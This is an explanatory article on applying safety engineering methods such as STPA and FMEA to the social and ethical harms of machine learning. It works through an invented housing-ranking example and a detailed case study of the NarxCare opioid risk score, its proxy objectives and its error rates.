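# Safety engineering for the social and ethical risks of machine learning: case studies, design controls and evidence of effect

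## How safety engineering traces harm to design decisions

Safety engineering is the practice of finding ways a system could cause a serious loss and changing the design before it does. It took shape around the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many accidents came from avoidable flaws in equipment and in how people had to work with it (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*). Aviation, nuclear power and medicine later adopted its methods. Since about 2020, a few research groups have applied them to machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The losses they look for include injury and death, but also wrongful suspicion, the leak of a secret, and the refusal of help to someone entitled to it.

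Rismani and colleagues call the chance of such outcomes *social and ethical risk*. They offer the phrase as a working definition, because the field has not agreed on one. It covers harm to people or society through unfairness, exclusion, loss of privacy, loss of autonomy and the like, as well as through injury. The literature on these harms is large: a survey by Renee Shelby and colleagues took in at least 170 articles, according to Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*. Five kinds come up again and again:

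- Unequal allocation: a system steers loans, jobs, housing or benefits away from people whose claim is as good as anyone's.
- Demeaning representation: an image generator returns a racial stereotype when someone asks for a picture of a criminal.
- Worse service for some groups: a speech recogniser mishears one accent far more often than another.
- Harm between people: someone uses the system against someone else, for instance to track a former partner.
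- Harm to society: false news spreads before an election, or an existing inequality hardens, without any single user being able to point to an injury.

### What a model's scores leave open

Developers mostly judge a model by its scores. An accuracy score is the share of test cases the model gets right, and a fairness score compares results across groups, such as error rates for women and men. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) argue that such scores describe one component, while social and ethical harm arises from the whole sociotechnical system, which consists of the software and the people, organisations and rules that build, use and govern it.

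In an invented example, a city has 100 applications for emergency housing waiting on a typical day, and its caseworkers have time to phone 40 applicants. A model ranks the applications, and the caseworkers phone from the top. The developers trained the model to predict which applicants would turn up at a night shelter within a month, because the city keeps good records of shelter stays but none of need. The model does well on test data, and its error rates are the same for every ethnic group the developers checked.

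A mother who sleeps in her car with her two children might avoid shelters because she fears that the authorities will take the children away. The model would correctly predict that she will not go to a shelter and rank her near the bottom, and her case would raise its accuracy.

The shelter stay is a proxy measure, a quantity that the developers optimise in place of the one that matters. A better proxy would help her, but it would not catch failures that happen after the model ranks the families. For example, the model might rank a family first, but the caseworker rings once, the family's phone has no credit, and the caseworker closes the file. No score computed from the model's output could detect this.

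The scores still matter. A model that ranks at random, or that works for only half the city, will do damage however well the housing office runs. Jatho and colleagues grant that tests of components are useful, but they object that there is no established way to combine such tests into an argument that the whole system is safe. They add that fairness scores capture human values only imperfectly.

### Reliable parts, unsafe system

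Engineers were debating the difference between reliability and safety long before machine learning, and Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, built much of her work on it. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time under given conditions. A failure is the inability of a part or system to meet those requirements. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are events that cause an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A chemical plant that makes its product every day without failure while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe, whereas a machine that often breaks down, but always into a harmless state, is safe but unreliable.

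Leveson's standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew such sensors did. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. According to Leveson, the legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

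The case is a little less clear-cut than Leveson suggests. The investigators had no flight data to confirm the explanation and could not rule out others, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. The software did have a requirement to ignore false signals from the legs, but the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reported that the requirement did not describe them, so the software designers did not properly allow for them. The chairman of the investigation blamed "inadequate software design and systems tests", according to Spaceflight Now. Whether the software "failed" therefore depends on how one reads its requirements. That arguably supports Leveson, since the flaw was in the specification and more reliable parts would not have fixed it.

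The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) describes an accident in which rental cars, their anti-theft devices and the ferries carrying them all worked as specified. A rental company in Washington State had fitted its cars with a device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off their engines, and when the ferries sailed, the movement triggered the device in every car. The disabled cars brought the ferry system to a standstill until tow trucks arrived.

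Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that software typically contributes to losses in this way. It does what its developers intended, but the intended behaviour is unsafe in the place where people use it. Failure is even harder to define for a learned model, because nobody writes down the right output for every input. The developers choose an objective and a test, and the housing model satisfies both while leaving a family in a car.

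### STPA, from the loss back to the design

If a system can do harm even when all its parts work, an analyst needs a method that starts from the harm. Leveson and Thomas's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Somebody or something has to keep the system out of dangerous states, and a loss means that this control was inadequate. The failure of a part is one of several ways control can fail. The method has four steps.

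*Define the purpose of the analysis.* The analysts begin with losses. A loss is any outcome that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable, and Leveson and Thomas include leaks of sensitive information and damage to reputation alongside death and injury. Their recipe is to list the stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. Social harm therefore enters the method without any change to the method. For the housing office the list might begin:

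- L-1: A household comes to harm for want of shelter.
- L-2: An applicant cannot find out, or contest, why the city passed them over.

Social harm is also hardest to handle at this step. Everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but the harms of AI systems are contested and depend on context, as Rismani and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper. An analysis can only work backwards from listed losses. If the city and its software supplier draw up the list on their own, they may well leave out L-2.

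Next come the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss when circumstances are at their worst. The distinction matters because designers do not control everything that goes into a loss. The housing office cannot decide how cold the night is or whether a cousin has a spare sofa. It can decide whom it phones. So:

- H-1: A household in urgent need goes more than two days without speaking to a caseworker. [L-1, L-2]

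The bracket records which losses the hazard can lead to, and every later result carries a similar link, so readers can trace any requirement back to the harm behind it. "The model ranks an application wrongly" would be a poor hazard because it names one part and one cause, and analysts who start there tend to overlook other causes, such as the phone without credit. Restating the original hazard as a requirement gives a first constraint on the whole system: a household in urgent need must speak to a caseworker within two days.

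*Model the control structure.* This step produces a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system, and what information comes back. A controller is a person, organisation or program that directs something else. It issues control actions, such as instructions, decisions or limits, and receives feedback. Each controller also has a process model, which is its picture of the state of whatever it controls. For a person, this is what they believe about that state. Controllers with more authority appear higher in the diagram. In the example, the city council sets the budget and rules for the housing office, the office sets the number of calls per day, the ranking model fills the call list, and the caseworkers phone the applicants.

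Drawing the arrows showing where information goes can be enough to expose a flaw. The developers receive information about shelter stays, but no one receives any about households that were never phoned and never went to a shelter.

*Identify unsafe control actions.* An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The analysts take each control action in the diagram and ask about four ways in which it could go wrong. Here is the result for one action of the ranking model, putting an application on today's call list:

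| How the action can be unsafe | In the housing example (each leads to H-1) |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The model leaves an application off the list when the household has nowhere to sleep tonight |
| The controller gives it | The model gives the last place on the list to a household with a safe room while an urgent application waits |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The model lists an application from a family on the street three days after it arrived |
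| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The model drops an application at the end of the day although nobody has reached the household, which is still on the street |

Each entry has to state the context, because an action that was always unsafe would never have been included in the design. The context must be the actual state of affairs ("the household has nowhere to sleep"), regardless of what the controller believes. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but that guarantee does not extend to the contexts, which the analysts have to think of themselves. Jatho and colleagues warn that the results of STPA depend on the analysts' expertise much more than those of a conventional safety analysis do.

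*Identify loss scenarios.* A loss scenario explains what causes an unsafe control action or why a correct control action fails to have its intended effect. For unsafe control actions, the handbook tells analysts to look for four causes: a controller failure, a flaw in how the controller decides, a bad instruction from another controller, or a process model that does not match reality because feedback was wrong, late, misread or absent.

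The case of the mother in the car is a failure of missing feedback. The model was trained to estimate need from shelter records that don't include her, and because nobody phones her, the city never learns that the ranking was wrong. Retraining on next year's records would repeat the mistake. The case of the family whose phone had no credit is the other kind of failure, in which the model gave the right control action but the system did not carry it out.

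From the scenarios, the analysts write safety requirements, which are conditions the system must meet so that the hazard does not arise. For the mother, one requirement could be that *the call list must include, within two days of applying, everyone who reports having nowhere to sleep, whatever their score.* Such requirements leave open how to meet them. The city would do that with design-level controls, which are changes to the system itself. It could add a rule to the software that puts such applications at the top of the list. It could also have caseworkers phone ten randomly chosen low-ranked applicants a day, which would supply the feedback missing from the diagram. The family without credit needs a different control, perhaps a text message and a walk-in desk.

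STPA does not estimate how often the problems it identifies will occur. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method, and they keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists or the operator would probably notice. This protects against wishful thinking, but it leaves analysts with a long list and little help in deciding what to fix first, apart from asking which losses are the gravest.

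### FMEA and the risk priority number

The older method does supply a ranking. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, or FMEA, dates from the military technology of the 1940s, and it starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. Rismani and colleagues set out the procedure roughly as follows:

1. List the functions of the system or part, or the steps of the process.
2. For each one, list the failure modes, the ways in which it can go wrong.
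3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity, S, from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how likely the failure is to occur, O, from 1 to 10.
5. Note how anyone would notice the failure and score the difficulty of detection, D, from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores.
7. Recommend an action for each failure mode, starting with the highest products.

The product is the risk priority number:

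RPN = S × O × D

It runs from 1 to 1,000. A high D means that the failure is *hard* to detect. (Rismani and colleagues word the scale the other way, from least to most likely to be detected. Taken literally, that would push a failure that everyone notices up the list and a hidden one down it.)

In the invented housing office, the step "phone the applicant" fails when the call does not get through. A family may then spend the night outside, so severity (S) is 9. Poor households often change numbers or run out of credit, so occurrence (O) is 6. The software files the case under "no response", together with people who no longer need help, so hardly anyone would spot the failure and detection (D) is 8. The product is 432. An overnight crash of the ranking software has S = 7, O = 2 and D = 1, because the caseworkers would see an empty screen when they arrived, and its product is 14. The office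 should deal with the failed calls first. Without the exercise, it might have spent its money on a backup server instead.

Multiplying the scores can be misleading. A rare catastrophe scored 10 × 2 × 2 and a common nuisance scored 2 × 5 × 4 both come to 40, but few people would call them equally urgent. The scores are also judgements, and someone who has slept in a car may rate a missed call as more severe than the office manager does.

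In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson calls FMEA unsuitable for safety analysis altogether, because it looks for failures of parts and misses accidents in which no part fails. The housing model illustrates this problem, but also suggests that she may overstate it. If the analysts write the model's function as "predict shelter stays", the mother in the car does not appear in the table, because the prediction about her was right. She would appear as a failure mode if they wrote "rank households by need" instead. So FMEA can catch a social harm if someone has already described the function in terms of what people need from it. STPA leads analysts towards that description because it has them start with losses.

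Much of the evidence that STPA finds more causes than older techniques comes from people close to the method. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older techniques did, and more. Writing in 2026, Leveson is more guarded about HAZOP, which searches for deviations from planned operation. She says there are very few scientific comparisons of the two methods, and many of the published ones use teams new to STPA or very simple systems. The comparison she rates highest concerns a fertiliser plant, where an expert HAZOP team listed 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that contributed to a hydrogen fire. That comparison doesn't show whether either method catches unfairness, and STPA was compared with FMEA on a single machine learning system only in later work on image generators.

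### Which controls to prefer

Both methods end in a list of possible controls, and safety engineers do not treat the items on it as equals. Leveson, in *Safety-III*, states the aim as eliminating, mitigating or controlling hazards. Spelled out, the order of preference has four levels, and for the housing office they might look like this:

1. Remove the hazard. The city hires enough caseworkers to phone all 100 applicants, and the ranking stops mattering.
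2. Make the hazard rarer. The software puts everyone with nowhere to sleep at the top of the list, whatever the score.
3. Stop the hazard from causing a loss. A household that has heard nothing after two days automatically receives a hotel voucher.
4. Limit the damage. An outreach team looks for people who are sleeping outside and brings them medical care.

Removing a hazard is the best option because it doesn't depend on any further safeguard working. It is also often the most expensive option, or means giving up the system. Leveson remarks that the surest protection against an accidental nuclear detonation is not to build the bomb. Controls at the bottom of the list have the advantage of working against causes nobody thought of. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* points out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way in which a ship might sink. The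 list of causes is never complete for social harms, which is a serious reason to keep an appeal route or a hardship fund even when the upstream controls look good.

The US military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882C*, ranks design for minimum risk first, then safety devices, then warning devices, then procedures and training. The 2012 edition allows signs, procedures and training where design changes are not feasible and warning devices do not reduce the risk enough. Under that edition, engineers should avoid relying on these measures alone for hazards in the two most severe classes, according to AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*. Warnings and training rank low because a warning works only if a person notices it, understands it and has the time and authority to act. The housing office could put a banner above the ranking ("scores may understate need")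 and train its caseworkers, but they would still have time for only 40 calls, and the ranking would still determine which 40 they made.

The four levels above describe where a control acts on the path from hazard to loss, while this military order describes what the control depends on. Training, for example, could make a hazard rarer or limit the damage afterwards, but in either case it ranks below a design change that does the same job. In *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, Jensen argues that published lists differ because their compilers confused distinctions of this sort, sorting strategies into categories and then assuming that the categories ran from most to least effective. He proposes three priorities (eliminate the hazard, use engineering controls, use administrative methods) and a separate list of nine strategies.

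### How the methods reached machine learning

Applying aircraft safety methods to machine learning took several years and began with proposals. In 2020 Deborah Raji and colleagues discussed FMEA as a tool for companies that audit their own machine learning systems. That year Raji and Roel Dobbe also criticised an influential 2016 list of AI safety problems for its overly narrow focus on the technology itself. In 2022 Dobbe argued for applying system safety, Leveson's tradition, to AI.

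None of this showed that the methods would work on social harm. Two teams investigated further, both including Edgar Jatho and Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners in the summer of 2022 and asked for their first reactions to STPA and FMEA. Jatho and colleagues observed that others had recommended safety frameworks for such risks but that their concrete use remained unexplored. They therefore ran STPA on two kinds of system already in use in the United States: a score for patients' risk of prescription drug abuse, and face recognition in criminal justice.

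## An opioid risk score used by doctors and pharmacists

When a pharmacy in the United States dispenses an opioid painkiller, it reports this to a state database called a prescription drug monitoring program. These databases cover controlled drugs, mainly opioids, sedatives and stimulants. State and federal agencies began building up this surveillance in the early 2000s, as deaths from opioids climbed. Doctors, pharmacists and law enforcement can look up a patient's history, according to *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

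Many of the programs show a score alongside the history. The most widely used scores come from NarxCare, a product of Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health). NarxCare calculates three Narx Scores, one each for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. It also calculates an Overdose Risk Score from 0 to 999, which is supposed to indicate the patient's risk of dying from an accidental overdose. The scores can appear in medical records next to the patient's height, weight and allergies (Buonora et al., 2023).

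Estimates of how many programs use NarxCare vary. McElfresh and colleagues give 44 of 54, and *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* gives 52 of 54. Jatho and colleagues searched official websites and could confirm a score based on machine learning in 27 of 51 jurisdictions. Some of the difference may come from counting different products, since Bamboo Health sells NarxCare separately from the software that runs the databases. Even by the lowest count, the scores affect the care of a very large number of people. Most programs require doctors and pharmacists to consult a score before they prescribe or dispense certain drugs.

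### An analysis from public documents

The first STPA of such a score appeared in a short workshop paper by Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2022), *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*, and the longer 2023 paper contains the tables. The team consisted of five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an expert in STPA, with no doctor, pharmacist or patient in pain. Their absence matters because the results of an STPA depend heavily on what the analysts know, although the team credits the sociologist with improving both this analysis and the later one on face recognition.

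The team had no access to the real scoring system or its data. They worked from user manuals, pharmacy workflows, state laws, training documents and earlier reconstructions of similar models by other researchers, and they call the system they analysed "notional". They considered these sources sufficient because STPA works from the top down, starting with losses and who directs whom. Relying on them is reasonable for the control structure, most of which is public, but riskier for claims about what the model was trained to predict, which include the paper's main finding.

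The analysts first listed about thirty losses. Some fall on patients, such as untreated pain, a pharmacy that turns them away, or a higher score because they are poor and the method of payment counts against them. Others fall on doctors and pharmacists, who may lose a licence or pay more for insurance. The team then reduced the list to five groups:

- L1: death, injury or disability, including untreated pain
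- L2: unequal benefit or harm between groups
- L3: social or economic injury, such as a lost job, damage to a family or a loss of privacy
- L4: worse health care, including abandonment by a doctor and the doctor's own loss of clinical judgement
- L5: coerced criminality or unsafe treatment, where patients resort to illegal drugs or attract the attention of the police

They linked eleven hazards to these groups. The table below gives the number of loss groups that each hazard can lead to.

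| Hazard | Loss groups (of 5) |
|---|---|
| H1: the doctor prescribes too much | 2 |
| H2: the doctor prescribes too little | 3 |
| H3A: the score is inappropriately high | 4 |
| H3B: the score is inappropriately low | 2 |
| H4: the score leaks | 5 |
| H5: the data are problematic or biased | 2 |
| H6: a doctor abandons the patient | 4 |
| H7: the patient does not get the most effective treatment | 4 |
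| H8: the patient gives up on the medical system | 3 |
| H9: there are too many false positives | 4 |
| H10: there are too many false negatives | 2 |

Scores that are too high lead to four kinds of loss, and scores that are too low lead to two. Anyone who thinks of the score only as protection against overdoses would probably expect the reverse. The counts do not measure how severe each hazard is. A leak has the highest count, but a low score can hide an approaching overdose, which can be fatal.

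Entries H5, H9 and H10 also fall short of Leveson and Thomas's own standard, because each names a fault in one component. The list therefore includes both "too many false positives" and "a doctor abandons the patient", although the first may cause the second. H2, H6, H7 and H8 work better because they describe what has happened to the patient, whatever the cause.

### The unsafe control actions for the score

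The control structure had seven main loops, and the team analysed the two they thought had the most impact. One was patient care, where the score reaches a doctor or pharmacist who is deciding on treatment. The other covered the developers' decisions about the problem and the data. The team also changed the fourth STPA question from whether a control action stops too soon or lasts too long to whether the score could be too low or too high, because a score has no duration.

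The patient-care loop has a single control action, the risk score:

| How the score can be unsafe | Hazards in the paper |
|---|---|
| Not given | The score defaults to zero, which is hazardous if the patient is susceptible to addiction (H1) |
| Given | H6, H7, H8 |
| Too early or too late | Not applicable |
| Too low | H1, H3, H10 |
| Too high | H2, H3A, H6, H7, H8, H9 |

The "not given" entry describes an ambiguity on the screen, because zero is also a legitimate score. In *Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use*, a study of knee-replacement patients, an Overdose Risk Score of zero means the patient has no history of prescriptions for these drugs. If a failed lookup also produces a zero, a doctor cannot distinguish a patient with no such history from one whose record was not retrieved.

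"Given" is arguably the most important entry in the paper. It links the mere presence of a score, even a correct one, to abandonment (H6), worse treatment (H7) and patients who give up on medicine (H8). A more accurate model would not prevent these harms, because a doctor can respond to a correct high-risk score by turning the patient away.

The team marked timing as not applicable, which looks like an oversight. If a patient collects a large prescription on Monday and the pharmacy's report reaches the database on Thursday, a doctor who checks on Tuesday sees an outdated score, which is as dangerous here as a score that is too low.

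In the developers' loop, the analysts examined five decisions: how to define the problem, what objective to train for, which data to use, which features to use, and how to put the data on a common scale. The choice of objective can lead to every hazard in the table except a leak. The two loops together contain thirteen unsafe control actions, four from the score and nine from the developers' decisions.

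### Diversion, overdose and what the score predicts

States adopted the scores to reduce addiction and overdoses, but according to the main finding of Jatho and colleagues, the score is optimised to minimise drug diversion. Diversion covers selling or passing on prescription drugs, as well as using them in ways the prescriber did not intend. It is then a proxy, and minimising it serves the states' goal only if less diversion means fewer deaths.

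Signs that a patient is diverting opioids can be a poor guide to the patient's own risk of harm. A patient with several illnesses may see four specialists and use three pharmacies, as might someone who collects pills to sell. A woman may also take a dangerous dose obtained from one doctor and one pharmacy without diverting any pills. Jatho and colleagues compare this to a well-known health-needs score with a similar mismatch.

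Technical documentation that Bamboo Health released in September 2023, seven months after the longer paper came out, complicates the finding. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) describe its contents in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation*. The company took more than 5,000 people in a Midwestern state whose autopsies showed an accidental overdose, and matched them by age and gender to 500,000 patients who had received controlled drugs and had not died of an overdose. It then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to tell the two groups apart.

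The Overdose Risk Score was trained on overdose deaths. Jatho and colleagues had some evidence of this, since they quote state manuals that call key variables "predictive of unintentional overdose death". Their finding about the objective appears to be wrong as worded for this score, and fits the monitoring programs better. For instance, White (2019), in *Essays in Health Economics*, describes prescription monitoring as a policy intended to restrict diversion. The score's inputs also include classic signs of diversion, such as the numbers of prescribers and pharmacies.

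A doctor deciding whether to write a prescription also needs to know whether refusing would make the patient's death less likely. The score estimates only how likely the death is, so this mismatch would remain even if it predicted overdose deaths perfectly. Two high-risk patients could both have a score of 650, yet a smaller dose might save one's life, while a sudden refusal might lead the other, who has taken opioids for years, to overdose. McElfresh and colleagues cite the economist Angela Kilby for the broader argument that models predicting opioid use do not align with the goal of improving care.

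Jatho and colleagues present the diversion finding as evidence for STPA. They acknowledge that others had already identified the mismatch, but say that they found it in the first steps of STPA, whereas the earlier researchers had needed a great deal of work. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team had used that earlier research to reconstruct the system, and an analyst who has read about a problem will find it quickly with almost any method. A fair test of STPA would use a team that had not read the literature.

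### From a cautious doctor to an illegal supplier

The paper also traces how a measure meant to protect a patient might harm them. Because patients' combined scores affect how their doctor is judged, a doctor with many high-scoring patients may worry about an investigation and refuse an opioid to a patient who needs it, or drop the patient altogether. In this scenario, the patient is still in pain, cannot find another doctor, and buys pills or heroin from a dealer. With no control over the dose and no medical supervision, the patient overdoses, or is arrested for buying illegal drugs.

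The evidence for these steps is uneven. Doctors have some reason to be afraid. In 2016, police and federal agents raided the office of Lesly Pompy, a pain specialist in Michigan, because of his prescribing patterns. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* reports that he lost his licence a year later, faced criminal charges in 2018 and was acquitted of all of them by a jury in January 2023. Pompy believes that data systems played a part in the case, but that does not establish that anyone added up his patients' NarxCare scores. The specific mechanism in the paper, pressure from the total, is therefore an inference.

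The refusals are better documented. Elizabeth Amirault, a woman with chronic pain who was waiting for a scan before a hip replacement, told KFF Health News that a nurse practitioner in Indiana refused her narcotics in 2022 because her Narx Score was so high. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has warned that data from monitoring programs have led clinicians to dismiss patients. Oliva and Pendo (2025) conclude from the research that overreliance on the scores leads clinicians to refuse treatment or to treat patients inappropriately, particularly those with chronic pain, disabilities or addiction. McElfresh and colleagues, more cautiously, cite studies in which doctors used monitoring data to turn patients away, and say the same should be expected of scores derived from the data. None of these sources gives a rate of refusal, and nobody seems to know how many refusals would have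 happened without the score.

The evidence that patients move to illegal drugs consists of testimony and some indirect statistics. Bev Schechtman, the vice president of a patient advocacy group, told KFF Health News that some patients had turned to illicit sources after losing their prescriptions. Kilby (2016), in *The economics of pain management*, compared counties on either side of state borders to see what happened when a neighbouring state cracked down on prescription opioids. In the short run, people substituted heroin when the illicit supply of prescription opioids shrank. In the long run, fewer medical prescriptions reduced demand for heroin. Kilby's result supports the paper's account for people who are already dependent, but counts against it for those who might never become dependent if doctors prescribed less.

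The score probably cannot detect this harm. According to the documentation, the model uses features such as doses, prescribers and pharmacies over the past two years. A patient whom every doctor refuses stops adding to those counts, so the score should fall over time even if the patient is buying heroin.

### What monitoring did to deaths and to people in pain

To support their argument, Jatho and colleagues cite national statistics showing that diversion and opioid prescribing fell and overdose deaths rose as states adopted monitoring programs. They suggest that reducing diversion might therefore have caused more deaths. These trends are not enough to establish that, because something else may have increased deaths over the same years.

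Kilby's thesis has stronger evidence. States introduced their monitoring laws at different times, so Kilby could compare changes in states that had just introduced one with changes in states that had not. This largely removes the effect of a nationwide surge in deaths, which affects both groups. Kilby estimates that the laws *reduced* opioid overdose deaths by about 12%.

A monitoring law can reduce deaths by 12% even if deaths rise after it takes effect. Suppose deaths in a state grew from 100 to 150 a year after the law came in, but would have reached 170 without it. The law then prevented about 12% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred, although anyone looking only at the trend would conclude that it had failed.

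Patients in pain bore much of the harm. Kilby found more pain among hospital patients, more missed work among injured and disabled people, and higher medical spending. By a rough calculation, the extra spending and lost wages came to $12.1 billion a year, and the lives saved were worth $7.3 billion a year. Kilby treats the two as similar in size, which seems fair given how rough the estimates are. The larger figure covers only medical spending and lost wages, so including a dollar value for pain would raise it.

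These results concern the monitoring laws and provide little evidence about the score. Kilby finished the thesis in 2016, two years before states such as West Virginia and North Carolina built NarxCare into doctors' record systems. The laws may not even have worked by giving doctors information. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022) studied Kentucky, where a requirement to check the database sharply reduced opioid prescribing. They point out that such a requirement is also a nuisance, because the doctor has to log in and search before writing each prescription. A busy doctor might prescribe fewer opioids to avoid the trouble, which would affect a patient with severe pain and a clean record as much as anyone else.

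### How often the score is wrong

Jatho and colleagues also take two figures from Kilby's work. The figures describe models built from data and features similar to NarxCare's, not NarxCare itself. Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, 11% had the problem the model was meant to detect. That 11% made up 37% of all patients who had it.

Out of 100,000 patients, the model flags the top 1%, or 1,000 people, and is correct about 110 of them. If those 110 are 37% of all cases, there are about 297 cases in total (110 / 0.37), and the model misses about 187 of them.

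| | Has the problem | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 1% of scores | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |
| Below the top 1% | 187 | 98,813 | 99,000 |
| Total | 297 | 99,703 | 100,000 |

The two percentages come from Jatho and colleagues, who cite Kilby's thesis and a 2021 paper on predicting opioid use disorder, the medical term for opioid addiction, which Kilby presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. The percentages seem at least plausible, since they imply that about 0.3% of patients have the problem, and a large study of a different score found nearly the same rate.

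That study, *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model*, followed 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems. Epic makes software for medical records, and its score is a competitor of NarxCare's. The score flagged 2,665 patients as high risk, and 185 of them had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder within a year. A further 2,177 cases occurred among the patients it had rated low risk. In total 0.34% of patients had one of these outcomes. About 7% of the flags were right, and the score caught about 8% of the cases. (Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'* gives 92.2% as the false positive rate among those flagged, but that figure matches the share of cases the score missed. The share of flags that were wrong was 93.1%.)

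Such models can still be useful. In Kilby's figures, a flagged patient is 37 times as likely to have the problem as an average patient (11% against 0.3%). Most flags are wrong because the problem is rare. Of every 1,000 flagged patients, 890 are false alarms, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the doctor does next, which the error rates don't measure. If the doctor offers naloxone, a drug that reverses an opioid overdose, 890 people receive an offer they did not need. If the doctor refuses painkillers, those 890 may be left in pain for no reason, and the 110 with a real problem may be worse off too.

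Bamboo Health reports much better results for its own model, including a precision (the share of flagged patients who are true cases) of 0.75. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the model's performance from the published documentation, using California's monitoring data and a national database of insurance claims. They tested several kinds of model, including neural networks, and added data on income, education and other features of the patient's neighbourhood. Their models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32. Their F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of true cases caught, ranged from 0.02 to 0.39, compared with 0.65 for the company's model.

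The gap does not show that Bamboo Health's figures are false, and Wang and colleagues explicitly say they do not claim this. Their models predicted a different outcome. In the California data, they had to count patients who received medication for opioid use disorder, which misses people with the disorder who get no treatment. The company may also use features or data preparation steps that it has not published. Wang and colleagues also raise the possibility of data leakage, where information about the outcome gets into the training data and makes a model look better than it is.

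The mix of patients could also explain part of the gap. The company's data contained about one death for every 100 survivors. If the company measured precision on that mix, a precision of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.65 imply that the model caught 57% of the deaths and wrongly flagged about 0.19% of the survivors. Suppose doctors use the model on 100,000 patients of whom 100 will die of an overdose, which is about a tenth of the death rate in the company's data. At the same rates of detection and error, the model would correctly flag 57 patients and wrongly flag about 191, so its precision would fall to 57 / 248, or 23%.

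### Validation, bias and regulation

Bamboo Health has promoted an independent, peer-reviewed study that found its Narcotic Score useful as an initial screen for opioid risk. Oliva and Pendo's statement that no federal agency or peer review has ever validated the platforms is therefore too strong. McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies of the Overdose Risk Score, with patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. In these studies, the score was somewhat predictive and about as good as simpler checklists of warning signs. They found no studies of how the score performs for different groups of patients or how it affects patients' health.

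Buonora and colleagues, in a passage quoted by Drug Policy Facts, cite a study in which falsely high Narx Scores were most common among patients in more severe pain and among those who were widowed, on leave, retired or disabled. This is worrying because these are often the patients who most need pain relief. The law review article *Dosing Discrimination* lists criminal history, sexual trauma, payment method and distance travelled among NarxCare's risk indicators. But the features that Wang and colleagues took from the 2023 documentation were mainly doses and counts of prescribers and pharmacies, so the more alarming items on that list may not apply to the current Overdose Risk Score. Doses and counts can still unfairly raise the score of someone with a complicated illness.

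When KFF Health News asked about the Overdose Risk Score in 2023, Bamboo Health did not share the formula or answer questions about its accuracy. The company said that it continued to review and validate the algorithm, and that its tools should never replace a doctor's decision. McElfresh and colleagues found marketing materials in which the company says that the score is only for "raising awareness", but also user guides in which it recommends particular actions for particular ranges of the score. In STPA terms, the company has not settled what the control action is, so it is unclear whether a doctor who refuses a prescription to a patient who scores 650 is misusing the score or following the guide.

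Regulators have done little. Under guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), software that calculates a patient's risk of a disease counts as a medical device and needs oversight. Yet Wang and colleagues noted in February 2026 that NarxCare had remained on the market without the review that devices normally undergo before sale. They call this a regulatory gap and observe that federal policy has moved towards removing barriers to AI, with an executive order to that effect in January 2025.

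The US veterans' health service took more care with its own tool, the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM). Its developers specified that a high score should prompt a review of the patient's case. They tested its predictions on more than 1.1 million patients, nearly all the veterans with an opioid prescription from the service in 2010, and researchers later ran randomised evaluations of its use. McElfresh and colleagues report that STORM still predicts less well for veterans who are older, female or not white. No check for such differences has been made public for NarxCare.

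### Controls that follow from the tables

Jatho and colleagues set out in the 2022 paper to develop concrete design-level controls, but in the longer version they mostly leave these to the developers. They see this as a strength because each state can then choose the cheapest or most effective solution. They do make two general recommendations. The other controls in this table illustrate what the rows could lead to.

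| Row in the analysis | Possible control | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Score not given (H1) | When a lookup fails, the screen shows "no score available" and never a zero | Illustration |
| Score given (H6, H7, H8) | A high score opens a case review with options such as naloxone or a pain specialist, and a clinic may not discharge the patient until another has accepted them | Illustration, the review modelled on STORM |
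| Score too high (H3A, H9) | Patients can see their score and the records behind it, and a named office corrects errors within three days | Illustration |
| Choice of objective (H1–H3, H5–H10) | Developers check whether the objective really serves the goal of fewer overdoses and less addiction | Jatho and colleagues |
| Score too low or too high (H9, H10) | The state measures how often the score is wrong and arranges care to compensate | Jatho and colleagues |

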